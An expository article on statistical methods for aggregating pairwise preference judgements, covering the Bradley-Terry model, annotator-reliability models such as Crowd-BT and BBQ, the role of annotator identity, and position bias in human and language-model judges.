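# Annotator reliability and bias in aggregating pairwise judgements, with and without annotator identity

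## Pairwise judgements, the Bradley-Terry model and annotator identity

A pairwise judgement is one annotator's choice between two items, such as which of two web pages better answers a query or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. The annotator may be a paid worker, an expert, a visitor to a website or a language model. Organisations collect many such judgements (public leaderboards call them votes), fit a statistical model that gives each item a score, and rank the items by score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to the 1920s. Its basic form has a parameter for each item but none for the annotators, although annotators differ in care, habits and preferences. How much harm this omission does, and whether anyone can correct it, depends a good deal on whether the data show which judgements came from the same annotator.

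### Why annotators compare items in pairs

An alternative to pairwise judgements is to have people grade each item on a scale, but one person's "good" is another's "fair". Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, had six Microsoft employees assess search results for 51 queries, sometimes by giving a five-point grade and sometimes by picking the better of two pages. When one assessor preferred a page, another preferred the same page 75 to 77% of the time. When the researchers derived preferences from the grades, breaking ties at random, agreement was 66 or 67%. Some of this gap comes from the random tie-breaking. If assessors had agreed on more than 80% of the tied pairs, the grades would have produced higher agreement than the direct choices. Choosing was also quicker, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade.

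Those assessors were experienced. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, ran a similar comparison with paid crowd workers. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.498 for forced choices between two documents and 0.170 for grades. Allowing a third option, "equivalent", lowered agreement on pairs to 0.253. The time saving was less clear than in the earlier comparison. Including reading, workers took 34 seconds to judge a pair and 24 to judge a single document, though a pair has two documents to read.

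Twelve documents make 66 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so almost nobody collects judgements for every pair. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that an item's win rate depends on the quality of its opponents. Counting each item's wins over the collected pairs is therefore not enough, and a model is needed.

Search evaluation still uses pairwise judgements, now often with a language model as annotator. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes presenting each pair of documents to the model in both orders and accepting a winner only if the two answers agree. Some leaderboards also use pairwise judgements. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain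 that they chose this format because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric across so many people. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users.

The Bradley-Terry model probably has its widest consequences in reward models, which are networks that score replies so that developers can train a language model to produce high-scoring ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the most common objective for training reward models. The items compared are single replies, and most appear in very few comparisons, so the developer fits one function that computes a score from the prompt and the reply, rather than a separate score for each item as on a leaderboard.

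### From votes to scores

Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list later uses that run from journal citations to wine tasting and animal behaviour. Each item i has a score s_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring item's chance rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, and to 88% when they differ by 2.

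To estimate the scores, write w_ij for the number of judgements in which i beat j. If the judgements are independent once the scores are fixed, the log-likelihood of the data is

log L = sum over all pairs of [ w_ij log P(i beats j) + w_ji log P(j beats i) ],

and the fitted scores are those that make it as large as possible.

If item A beats item B in 20 votes out of 30, the odds are 2 to 1, and the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is log 2, about 0.69. If B also beats C in 20 votes out of 30, the gap between B and C is the same. The gap between A and C is then 1.39, which predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If 30 people then compare A with C and A wins only 18 times, no set of scores reproduces all three results. The best fit is a compromise, with A at 0.37, B at 0 and C at −0.37.

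| Pair | Votes | Observed share for the first item | Share under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 67% | 59% |
| B against C | 20–10 | 67% | 59% |
| A against C | 18–12 | 60% | 68% |

Under the fitted scores, each item's expected number of wins over its 60 votes exactly equals its actual number: 38 for A, 30 for B and 22 for C. This holds for any Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. Given how often each pair was compared, the win totals contain all the information in the votes about the scores.

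The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so analysts fix the zero point by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. A score from one leaderboard therefore can't be compared directly with a score from another.

The gaps between scores can be estimated only if a chain of comparisons links the items. In the comparison graph, each node is an item and each edge joins two items that annotators have compared. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the graph splits into two pieces, and an analyst can raise the scores of C and D by the same amount without changing the predicted probabilities for the pairs that were compared. More votes within each piece would not help. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the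 theory, includes a stricter condition. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the best-fitting scores are finite and unique only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An item that has won every vote breaks this condition, and the likelihood keeps rising as that item's score goes to infinity. The common remedy is a mild penalty or prior that keeps the scores close together.

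Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model but on a larger scale, where a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points. An Elo rating changes after every game, which gives recent results more weight, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and assumes fixed strengths. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that launched the leaderboard, explains that it moved from Elo to Bradley-Terry because most language models do not change between votes and the full vote history is available.

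### One probability for everyone

The log-likelihood above does not depend on who made each judgement. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, write it as a sum over triples of worker, winner and loser, but the worker appears only in the index of the sum, not in the summed term. The model therefore assumes that every judgement of a given pair follows the same probability, whoever makes it. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes this as assuming identical annotators with homogeneous noise. Reward models are trained under the same assumption. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with raters who use a scoring scale differently, notes that the standard training objective drops the annotator index and pools everyone, and that naively pooling such raters' scores produces a model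 of an average rater who may match no actual person.

The model can fail for reasons unrelated to annotators. If A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, no set of scores can represent all three preferences. This seems to be a minor problem for search results, since 96% of document triples had a consistent order when Hui and Berberich combined the forced choices of different workers by weighted majority. Disagreement between people who judge the same pair is much more common, and it has at least three sources that need different treatment.

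Low reliability is the simplest problem. An annotator's reliability is how closely their judgements follow the common order that the model assumes. Aczel and colleagues list familiar reasons why it drops: people rush, guess or lose focus. For example, someone paid by the page might click through the last few pages without reading them. The extreme case is a spammer, whose judgements carry no information, as if made by a coin toss. A reversed annotator, by contrast, mostly picks the item that the common order ranks lower, perhaps after misreading the question as "which is worse?".

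In the small example, suppose A's true chance of beating C is 80%, as the other votes implied, but only 10 of the 30 people who compared them were careful and the other 20 chose at random. A would then be expected to win 8 of the careful votes and 10 of the random ones, which gives the 18 wins in the table. Fitting the model to all the votes shrinks the estimated gap between A and B from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the people who compared A with B judged carefully.

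Bias is a tendency to favour items for a feature that should not count. Annotators who pick the item on the left when unsure, for example, have a position bias. Bugakova and colleagues add page style and colourful but irrelevant objects on the page as sources of bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions labellers who reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Unlike careless errors, biased errors lean one way, so more votes do not cancel them. If a quarter of the votes between A and C went to the left-hand item regardless of quality, and C was always on the left, we would again expect A to win 18 out of 30.

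Taste is a stable preference that differs from other people's and is not an error. One reader may want a two-line answer and another the full working, though both read carefully and would choose the same way tomorrow. Bugakova and colleagues also note that a document most users prefer can suit a minority less, without anyone in the minority being a spammer or malicious. Annotators are sometimes asked to judge by taste. Those for *Community Alignment*, the preference dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), were told to follow their own opinion and no external rubric. Taste can also produce the same count. If 20 of the 30 people choose A with probability 80% and the other 10 choose it with probability 20%, the expected number of wins for A is 16 + 2 = 18.

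So three quite different groups of people can produce the same 18–12 count, and an analyst cannot tell from the count alone which group it was. Statisticians have built models with annotator parameters for each case, but these models cannot separate bias from taste. That distinction depends on what the ranking is for, which someone has to decide. For example, a liking for long replies is a bias if the score is meant to measure accuracy, but a taste if it is meant to measure what users enjoy reading.

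### What the data record about annotators

Annotator identity here means a persistent label showing which judgements came from the same annotator. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of human judgements of face similarity, replaced each worker's Amazon Mechanical Turk account number with a random identifier, which works just as well for statistical purposes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 3,603 unique annotators with a median of 67 comparisons each, figures that could not be calculated without such labels. With these labels, an analyst can also examine how often one annotator departs from the rest, and in which direction.

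Linked judgements are a weaker form of annotator identity. Two or more judgements are known to come from the same unidentified annotator, but the link may not extend beyond one batch. Hui and Berberich gave crowd workers pages of eight document pairs plus one test question. If a file kept each page's judgements together but omitted the worker labels, we would know that one person made all eight choices on a page, but not whether that person also judged the next page. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about privacy in AI assistants, each annotator could make only one submission of six samples, so an annotator's complete record contains six judgements.

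Group attributes, such as age, nationality or gender, describe annotators without identifying them individually. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) uses demographic details and survey answers about online preferences to predict how people will rate a text, without needing to link responses to individuals. Group attributes may capture differences in taste between groups, but they are little use for finding one careless annotator in a careful group. A dataset can record both individual identity and group attributes, as *A View From Somewhere* does with its random identifiers and demographic fields.

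The lowest level of annotator information is none at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual preference dataset as containing only a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply for each judgement. These judgements are anonymous in the strict sense, because no label links those made by the same annotator. People also call data anonymous when only the names have been removed. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish each annotator's labels separately, preferably in anonymous form. A release with pseudonyms would satisfy that request but would still count as having identity here. However, collecting identifiers can itself threaten privacy when the task is sensitive, as *When the Majority is Wrong* points out.

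A platform may withhold annotator identity from outside analysts but keep it for itself. Chiang and colleagues describe a test that flags anomalous users by comparing the votes from one IP address with past votes on the same pairs of models. An IP address identifies a person only roughly, since a household may share one and a single person may use several. Still, a platform that stores IP addresses has some information about which votes came from the same person, even if it leaves that information out of the data it publishes. It could fit a model with annotator parameters privately, or release pseudonyms later.

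In some projects, even the collector doesn't know which annotator gave which answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people label datasets, describes a team that by design had no way to link annotators to their responses. The team had to warn annotators that they could not withdraw their answers later, because nobody would be able to tell which answers were theirs. For the same reason, nobody can estimate each annotator's reliability from the stored answers, and no later data release can make this possible.

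## Annotator reliability

If the data show which judgements came from the same annotator, an analyst can estimate each annotator's reliability together with the item scores. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) does this with a model called Crowd-BT, which researchers still use as a baseline. Crowd-BT improved rankings greatly in simulations with many bad annotators, but only slightly on real judgements of reading difficulty.

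### One extra number per annotator

Write p for the Bradley-Terry probability that item i beats item j. Crowd-BT gives annotator k a number η_k between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the annotator's judgement agrees with the true preference. Annotator k can end up choosing i in two ways: the true preference is for i and k reports it correctly, or the true preference is for j and k gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

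P(k chooses i over j) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p).

The "true preference" in this formula is drawn afresh from the Bradley-Terry model for each judgement, so it sometimes favours the lower-scoring item. Even an annotator with η = 1 picks the lower-scoring item 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Crowd-BT therefore has two layers of error. The Bradley-Terry error is common to all annotators and shrinks as the score gap grows. Each annotator also adds a personal error, which stays the same whatever the gap.

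The same formula can be written as

P(k chooses i over j) = 1/2 + (2η_k − 1)(p − 1/2).

For a spammer, η is 0.5, the factor 2η − 1 is zero, and the probability is 1/2 for every pair. Each of the spammer's judgements adds log 0.5 to the log-likelihood whatever the scores are, so the spammer has no effect on the ranking. For a completely reversed annotator, η is 0 and the probability is 1 − p. A vote for i from this person has the same effect as a vote for j from a perfect annotator, so the model can use the reversed judgements without losing information.

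In the earlier example, 30 people compared A with C. The 10 careful people split 8–2, and the 20 who answered at random split 10–10. Pooling their answers gives 18–12, so the gap estimated from this pair alone is log(18/12), or 0.41. If η is 1 for the careful people and 0.5 for the others, only the 8–2 split affects the estimate, which becomes log(8/2), or 1.39.

The reliabilities have to be estimated from the annotators' other judgements. If the scores are fixed and someone has judged 20 pairs, each with a gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model expects the higher-scoring item to win 88% of the time. If this person picked the higher-scoring item 16 times, the best-fitting η is 0.89. With 10 such picks it is 0.5, and with 4 it is 0.11. With 18 or more, the calculated value is above 1, so the estimate is capped at 1. An annotator with an estimate of 1 may therefore have made mistakes, but agreed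 with the scores at least as often as the model predicts. Since the scores come from everyone's judgements, η measures agreement with the other annotators, and a careful person with unusual taste can also get a low value.

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, use a model closely related to Crowd-BT. Their "probability of flipping" corresponds to 1 − η, and their algorithm also uses measured features of the items to predict which one should win. The main difference is that each pair has a single true preference, which every annotator either reports or flips. Two flawless annotators therefore always agree, whereas under Crowd-BT they agree only 61% of the time when the Bradley-Terry gap between the items is 1, because the preference is drawn separately for each judgement. A second version of Gupta and Narayanan's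 model lets an annotator's probability of flipping vary from pair to pair, which allows for people who are reliable on some kinds of item and not on others.

### Careless clicks and blurred perception

Another way to describe an unreliable annotator is to shrink the gap that the annotator perceives:

P(k chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (s_i − s_j))).

The multiplier γ_k is the annotator's discrimination. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives it by assuming that the annotator forms an impression of each item, equal to the item's score plus random noise divided by γ_k, and picks the item with the better impression. A discrimination of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0 the annotator is a spammer, and at negative values the annotator is reversed.

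The two kinds of parameter can describe annotators who look about equally unreliable overall but err on different pairs. The table gives the probability that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring item.

| Gap | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | Discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.993 |

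The Crowd-BT annotator gets about one obvious pair in ten wrong, and this error rate doesn't fall as pairs become more obvious. That would describe someone who reads well but sometimes clicks without looking. The annotator with low discrimination does worse on close pairs but almost never gets an obvious one wrong, which would describe someone who pays attention but knows little about the subject.

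This matters when an analyst uses easy pairs to judge how much to trust someone on hard ones. Suppose an annotator was right on 18 of 20 pairs with a gap of 5. Crowd-BT fits this record with η = 0.91, and the discrimination model fits it with a discrimination of 0.44. For pairs with a gap of 1, Crowd-BT then predicts that the annotator will choose the higher-scoring item 69% of the time. The discrimination model predicts 61%, so under that model two errors on easy pairs are enough to imply that the annotator judges close pairs poorly.

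Chen and colleagues argue against an earlier model in which annotators differ in how noisy their judgements are, because it can't tell a spammer from a reversed annotator. Adding noise only makes an annotator's answers closer to random. This is a fair objection to models in which discrimination must be positive, but Jin and colleagues avoid it by allowing negative values. They object in turn that the random flipping in Crowd-BT does not arise from noisy impressions of the items, so the model doesn't extend easily to annotators who rank three or more items at once. Neither objection seems decisive for pairwise data. The better model is the one that matches the kinds of errors the annotators make, which a project could check by looking at errors on obvious pairs.

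Discrimination also has no upper limit, so an expert can distinguish items more reliably than the Bradley-Terry curve predicts, which no annotator can do under Crowd-BT. This introduces another arbitrary scale, because doubling every score and halving every discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average discrimination to 1, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* suggests. Later models of leaderboard voters and language-model judges use the same discrimination multiplier.

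### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

Like the plain Bradley-Terry model, Crowd-BT may have no finite best-fitting scores when one group of items never loses to the rest. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a virtual item and pretending that a perfect annotator compared it twice with every real item, with one win and one loss. This links all the items in both directions, which makes the fitted scores finite. A weight λ controls how much these invented judgements count. Fixing the virtual item's score sets the zero point of the scale.

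The algorithm then alternates between improving the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and re-estimating each annotator's reliability with the scores held fixed, until the estimates barely change. Re-estimating the reliabilities is easy because, once the scores are fixed, each annotator can be treated separately. Each annotator's log-likelihood is a concave function of a single number, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

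Fitting the scores is harder in Crowd-BT than in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary model's log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so any method that keeps moving uphill reaches the best fit. Crowd-BT's log-likelihood is not concave in the scores, even when the reliabilities are fixed. A judgement that contradicts the current scores contributes about log(1 − η) once the gap is large, and widening the gap further changes this contribution by almost nothing. With η = 0.9 that floor is −2.3, whereas in the ordinary model an upset at a gap of 10 contributes −10. The floor stops one badly wrong judgement from moving the scores far, but it also flattens the likelihood in places and allows several peaks to form, so the algorithm may stop at the wrong one.

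The discrimination model is somewhat easier to optimize. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a family of noise distributions that includes the Bradley-Terry one, the problem is convex in the scores when the discriminations are fixed, and vice versa, but not convex in both together. Their algorithm takes small steps on each in turn, and their proof that it gets close to the true values applies only if it starts near enough to them. The starting values therefore matter in both models.

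### A ranking and its mirror image

One of the wrong peaks is always there, however many judgements the analyst collects. Change the sign of every score, so that the best item becomes the worst, and p becomes 1 − p for every pair. Now replace every η with 1 − η. The probability of each judgement becomes

(1 − η_k)(1 − p) + η_k p,

which is what it was before. A ranking in which most annotators are right and the reverse ranking in which most are wrong fit the data equally well. The virtual item doesn't break the tie, since one win and one loss pull a score equally towards the middle from either side. The discrimination model has the same problem if it allows negative values, because changing the sign of every score and every discrimination cancels out.

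The analyst has to choose between a ranking and its mirror image using an assumption or outside information. Chen and colleagues assume by default that annotators are competent, so they start with η = 1 for everybody. The first set of scores is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which the algorithm refines. If that fit mostly places better items above worse ones, the final ranking should too. Gupta and Narayanan instead start their algorithm from random values, which favour neither direction.

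When most annotators may be spammers or reversed, Chen and colleagues recommend using gold pairs, whose correct order experts have already settled. Each annotator's starting η is the share of gold pairs they answered correctly. If no expert is available, the researchers suggest treating a pair as gold when more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. Such pairs may help find a few careless annotators, but they can't reveal that the crowd as a whole is reversed, because the method assumes the majority is correct.

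### What Crowd-BT gained in 2013

To test the model, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 items and 100 annotators. They drew 400 pairs at random and had 10 annotators judge each, for 4,000 judgements in total. They varied the distribution of reliability among the annotators and measured accuracy as the share of all pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking would score 0.

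| Mean reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, default start | Crowd-BT, started from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

With good annotators Crowd-BT gains 2 or 3 percentage points, and with a mean reliability of 0.667 it gains 7. At a mean of 0.5 it still recovers most of the order, which would be impossible if every annotator guessed at random. These annotators varied widely around 0.5, and some were mostly right while others were mostly wrong. Bradley-Terry lets their judgements cancel out, whereas Crowd-BT reverses the judgements of those who were mostly wrong. It was perhaps lucky to succeed from the default start. The Bradley-Terry fit, at 0.542, was only slightly closer to the true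 order than to its reverse, and a slightly worse draw of annotators might have led Crowd-BT to the reversed order.

This happened at a mean of 0.333. The Bradley-Terry ranking was already reversed, and Crowd-BT started from it and ended with a worse score, 0.109. Flipping the Crowd-BT ranking would make it about 89% correct, almost the same as the 0.897 that Crowd-BT reached from the gold pairs, so its order was good and only the direction was wrong. Five gold pairs give a very crude estimate of an annotator's reliability, in steps of 0.2, but they were enough to settle the direction.

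In a further simulation with a mean reliability of 0.667, the researchers kept the total at 4,000 judgements but varied how often they repeated pairs. With the middle setting of λ, Crowd-BT's accuracy was 0.946 when each judgement was on a newly drawn pair, 0.894 with 10 judgements on each of 400 pairs, and 0.803 with 20 on each of 200. Bradley-Terry's accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.748. The correlation between estimated and true reliability stayed around 0.95 or higher. Repeating pairs therefore wasn't needed to find the bad annotators, and it gave less information about the items.

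The simulated annotators' errors suited Crowd-BT. Each annotator chose the better item with a fixed probability, however close the two items were. Real people probably find close pairs harder.

For the test on real data, the researchers used 491 documents with official reading levels from 1 to 12. On the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, 624 annotators in the United States and Canada read passages from two documents and decided which was more challenging. Each annotator could give at most 40 judgements, and together they gave 12,728, or about 20 each. The researchers fitted every model with five values of the weight λ, and the table shows each model's best accuracy.

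| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 0.6700 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.6815 |
| Bradley-Terry with a noise level for each annotator | 0.6862 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.6978 |

Crowd-BT, which models the reliability of the 624 annotators, ordered more pairs correctly than Bradley-Terry at every value of λ, so its lead doesn't depend on picking a favourable one. But the lead is only 1.6 percentage points at best.

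The annotators' competence is probably a large part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues say that the annotators on this task were fairly good, and their model gave about half of them the maximum reliability of 1. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 8,000 of the judgements, from 346 annotators, and found only six people who strongly favoured the left or right side of the screen. Those six gave 115 of the judgements, under 2%. The test would miss someone who clicked at random on both sides. In the simulation, a mean reliability of 0.909 gave a gain of 1.7 points, about the same as on the real data.

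This may not be the whole explanation. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) used 7,898 judgements on the same kind of reading task and reports only that the workers' average reliability was above 0.75. If the true average was close to 0.75, the simulations would suggest a gain of 3 to 7 points. The real annotators also gave about half as many judgements each as the simulated ones, which makes their reliability harder to estimate.

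The official reading levels may also limit the gain. All four methods got around 30% of the pairs wrong, although the annotators were apparently good. If most people find a level 6 text harder than a level 7 text, perhaps because of its subject, no reweighting of their judgements will restore the official order. Crowd-BT corrects only for annotators who disagree with the majority.

Reliability estimates can also help a project decide whom to ask next. Chen and colleagues built a version of Crowd-BT that updates after every judgement and then chooses the pair and annotator expected to provide the most information. A judgement from someone who currently looks like a spammer does not change the scores. A tuning weight sets how much priority the algorithm gives to learning about annotators relative to items. On the reading data, reaching 98% of the best accuracy took 7,250 randomly chosen judgements,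 compared with 1,400 chosen by the algorithm.

Most of this saving seems to have little to do with testing annotators. The algorithm needed 1,850 judgements when the tuning weight was zero, meaning it placed no value on learning about them. It needed fewer judgements to reach 95% of the best accuracy with the weight at zero than with it on (700 against 850). The advantage over TrueSkill, a simpler updating method that ignores who made each judgement, was again small once all the data were in (accuracy of 0.682 against 0.672). *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* proposes another rule for choosing pairs and workers, and also reports that Crowd-BT reached a similar accuracy as the budget grew.

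### A Bayesian version

Aczel and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a model called BBQ, short for Bayesian Bradley-Terry with Quality. An annotator of quality q makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(k chooses i over j) = q_k p + (1 − q_k)/2.

This formula is the same as Crowd-BT's if η = (1 + q)/2. For example, an annotator who tosses a coin for one judgement in five has q = 0.8. Half of those tosses give the right answer, so η is 0.9.

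BBQ changes the permitted range and the fitting. Since q can't go below 0, η can't go below 0.5. A reversed annotator gets a quality near 0, and the model ignores their judgements instead of inverting them, which loses information that Crowd-BT would use. But the limit rules out the mirror-image ranking, which would fit equally well only if annotators could have negative quality. Using this limit means assuming that no annotator is worse than a coin toss, which most projects would probably accept.

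The fitting uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden quantities, which here are whether each judgement was informed or a coin toss. In each round, the algorithm calculates the probability that each judgement was informed, given the current scores and qualities. For an annotator with q = 0.8 and a pair with a gap of 5, this probability is 0.89 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring item and 0.05 if they picked the other. At a gap of 1, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.68, since even an informed judgement often favours the lower-scoring item when the gap is small. The algorithm then updates the scores, weighting each judgement by its probability of being informed, and sets each annotator's quality to the average probability across their judgements, adjusted by a prior.

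With the researchers' settings, the prior has the same effect as ten extra judgements by each annotator, nine of them informed. If an annotator has made only a few judgements, their estimated quality therefore stays close to 0.9 unless the evidence against them is strong. Each round is guaranteed not to worsen the fit, and the researchers stress this convergence guarantee when comparing BBQ with gradient-based methods. The algorithm may still not find the best fit overall.

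Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that has no annotator parameters. They repeatedly resampled the annotators in each dataset, refitted the models and counted how often each model put the right item first. The results below are for three datasets, one also split in two. IHQ covers 28 image compression models and contains judgements of which compressed image looks more like the original. Its screened annotators had passed checks of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display. ConHa also concerns image compression, and HUMAINE compares language models.

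| Data | Annotators | Judgements | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHQ, screened | 50 | 2,012 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, unscreened | 62 | 2,062 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| IHQ, all | 112 | 4,074 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| ConHa | 40 | 1,531 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| HUMAINE | 1,977 | 105,220 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

Modelling the annotators' reliability made almost no difference when they had passed a screening and a large difference when they hadn't, which agrees with the 2013 simulations. On three other datasets, where the annotators were few or careful, all the methods put the right item first at least 98% of the time.

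The gains almost disappear, however, across the whole ranking, because knowing who was reliable helped to decide a close contest for first place but hardly changed the rest of the order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the unscreened IHQ data, tau was 0.837 for Bayesian Bradley-Terry and 0.843 for BBQ. On the full IHQ data, the two values differed by less than 0.001.

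Even the gain in first places may owe less to the annotator parameters than the table suggests. Aczel and colleagues also tried different priors on the item scores. With a prior that pulls the scores much closer together, Bayesian Bradley-Terry, which has no annotator parameters, found the right winner on the full IHQ data at least 99.5% of the time. So a stronger prior alone matched BBQ on this measure, though the overall ranking was slightly worse. On ConHa, the stronger prior raised Bayesian Bradley-Terry to between 70% and 73%, and BBQ still led by a few points in most settings. Modelling the annotators probably helped there, but by less than the 20 points in the main comparison.

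The Crowd-BT results also need careful interpretation, because Aczel and colleagues used Google Research's implementation, which fits the model by gradient descent instead of the 2013 alternating algorithm. It failed to converge with only one or two annotators, and on HUMAINE it did worse than the model that ignored annotators. Since BBQ and Crowd-BT share a formula when no annotator is reversed, the fitting and the priors are more likely to have caused these failures than the use of a reliability parameter.

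The definition of the correct ranking also varies between datasets. For IHQ and HUMAINE, the researchers took it from an outside leaderboard. For the others, they used the ranking from the full dataset, which tests whether a method's answers are stable, not whether they are correct. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which offers this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the IHQ study. The largest gains come from that study, so an independent test on unscreened annotators would be valuable.

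### Comparing the models on one dataset

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares the two kinds of reliability parameter more directly. It fits seven models to the reading-difficulty data and measures Kendall's tau between each model's ranking and the official levels. Three multiply the gap by an annotator's discrimination and differ only in the shape of the noise. Two others are based on the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one.

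| Model | Annotator parameter | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Three discrimination models | Discrimination | 0.368–0.375 |
| Crowd-BT | η | 0.354 |
| Bradley-Terry | None | 0.340 |
| Thurstone with Crowd-BT's parameter | η | 0.339 |
| Thurstone | None | 0.338 |

The best discrimination models gain 0.035 in Kendall's tau over Bradley-Terry, more than twice the gain of Crowd-BT. Tau is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, so this is a little under 2 more correct pairs per hundred. The result fits the discrimination model's assumption that people make most of their mistakes on texts of similar difficulty. But the differences are small and come from a single dataset, and the table has no error bars. The experiment is also described as semi-synthetic, with simulated annotators alongside the 624 real ones, which makes it weaker evidence about real crowds.

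The Thurstone results are a further reason for caution. Chen and colleagues expected their parameter to work equally well in a Thurstone model, but here it raised tau by only 0.001. If a slight change in the curve can remove the benefit of modelling reliability, some of the differences in the table may reflect how well each algorithm ran.

According to a theorem in the same work, a discrimination model estimates scores with a smaller variance than a model that treats all annotators alike, provided that annotators differ in discrimination, the data follow the discrimination model, and there are enough judgements. The theorem gives a reason to expect some gain from knowing who made each judgement, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be. It also doesn't cover annotators who make careless errors of the kind Crowd-BT describes, because the discrimination model would then be wrong too.

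Models that ranked the items better did not always give more accurate scores. Plain Bradley-Terry had the lowest squared error of the seven models against the official reading levels, at 7.8, compared with 8.3 for Crowd-BT and between 8.7 and 9.0 for the discrimination models. A project that needs only the order of the items might therefore choose a different model from one that uses the scores as measurements.

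## Systematic bias in judgements

Collecting more judgements averages out random errors but not biased ones. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but every annotator favours longer answers by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The longer answer's share of the votes then settles at 62%, and further votes only make the analyst more confident of a difference in quality that does not exist.

If the data record which item was on the left, an analyst can estimate the average effect of position from anonymous judgements. If annotators have different biases, the analyst needs annotator identity to estimate them. If all annotators favour the same feature of the items, such as length, identity is not enough, because the votes would look the same if longer answers were better.

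### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest bias to detect, because an experimenter can show the same pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with three language models judging summaries. It classed 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's cases as position-biased. In 794 of these, the model picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it picked whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini had 329 position-biased cases and also leaned heavily towards the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and leaned only slightly.

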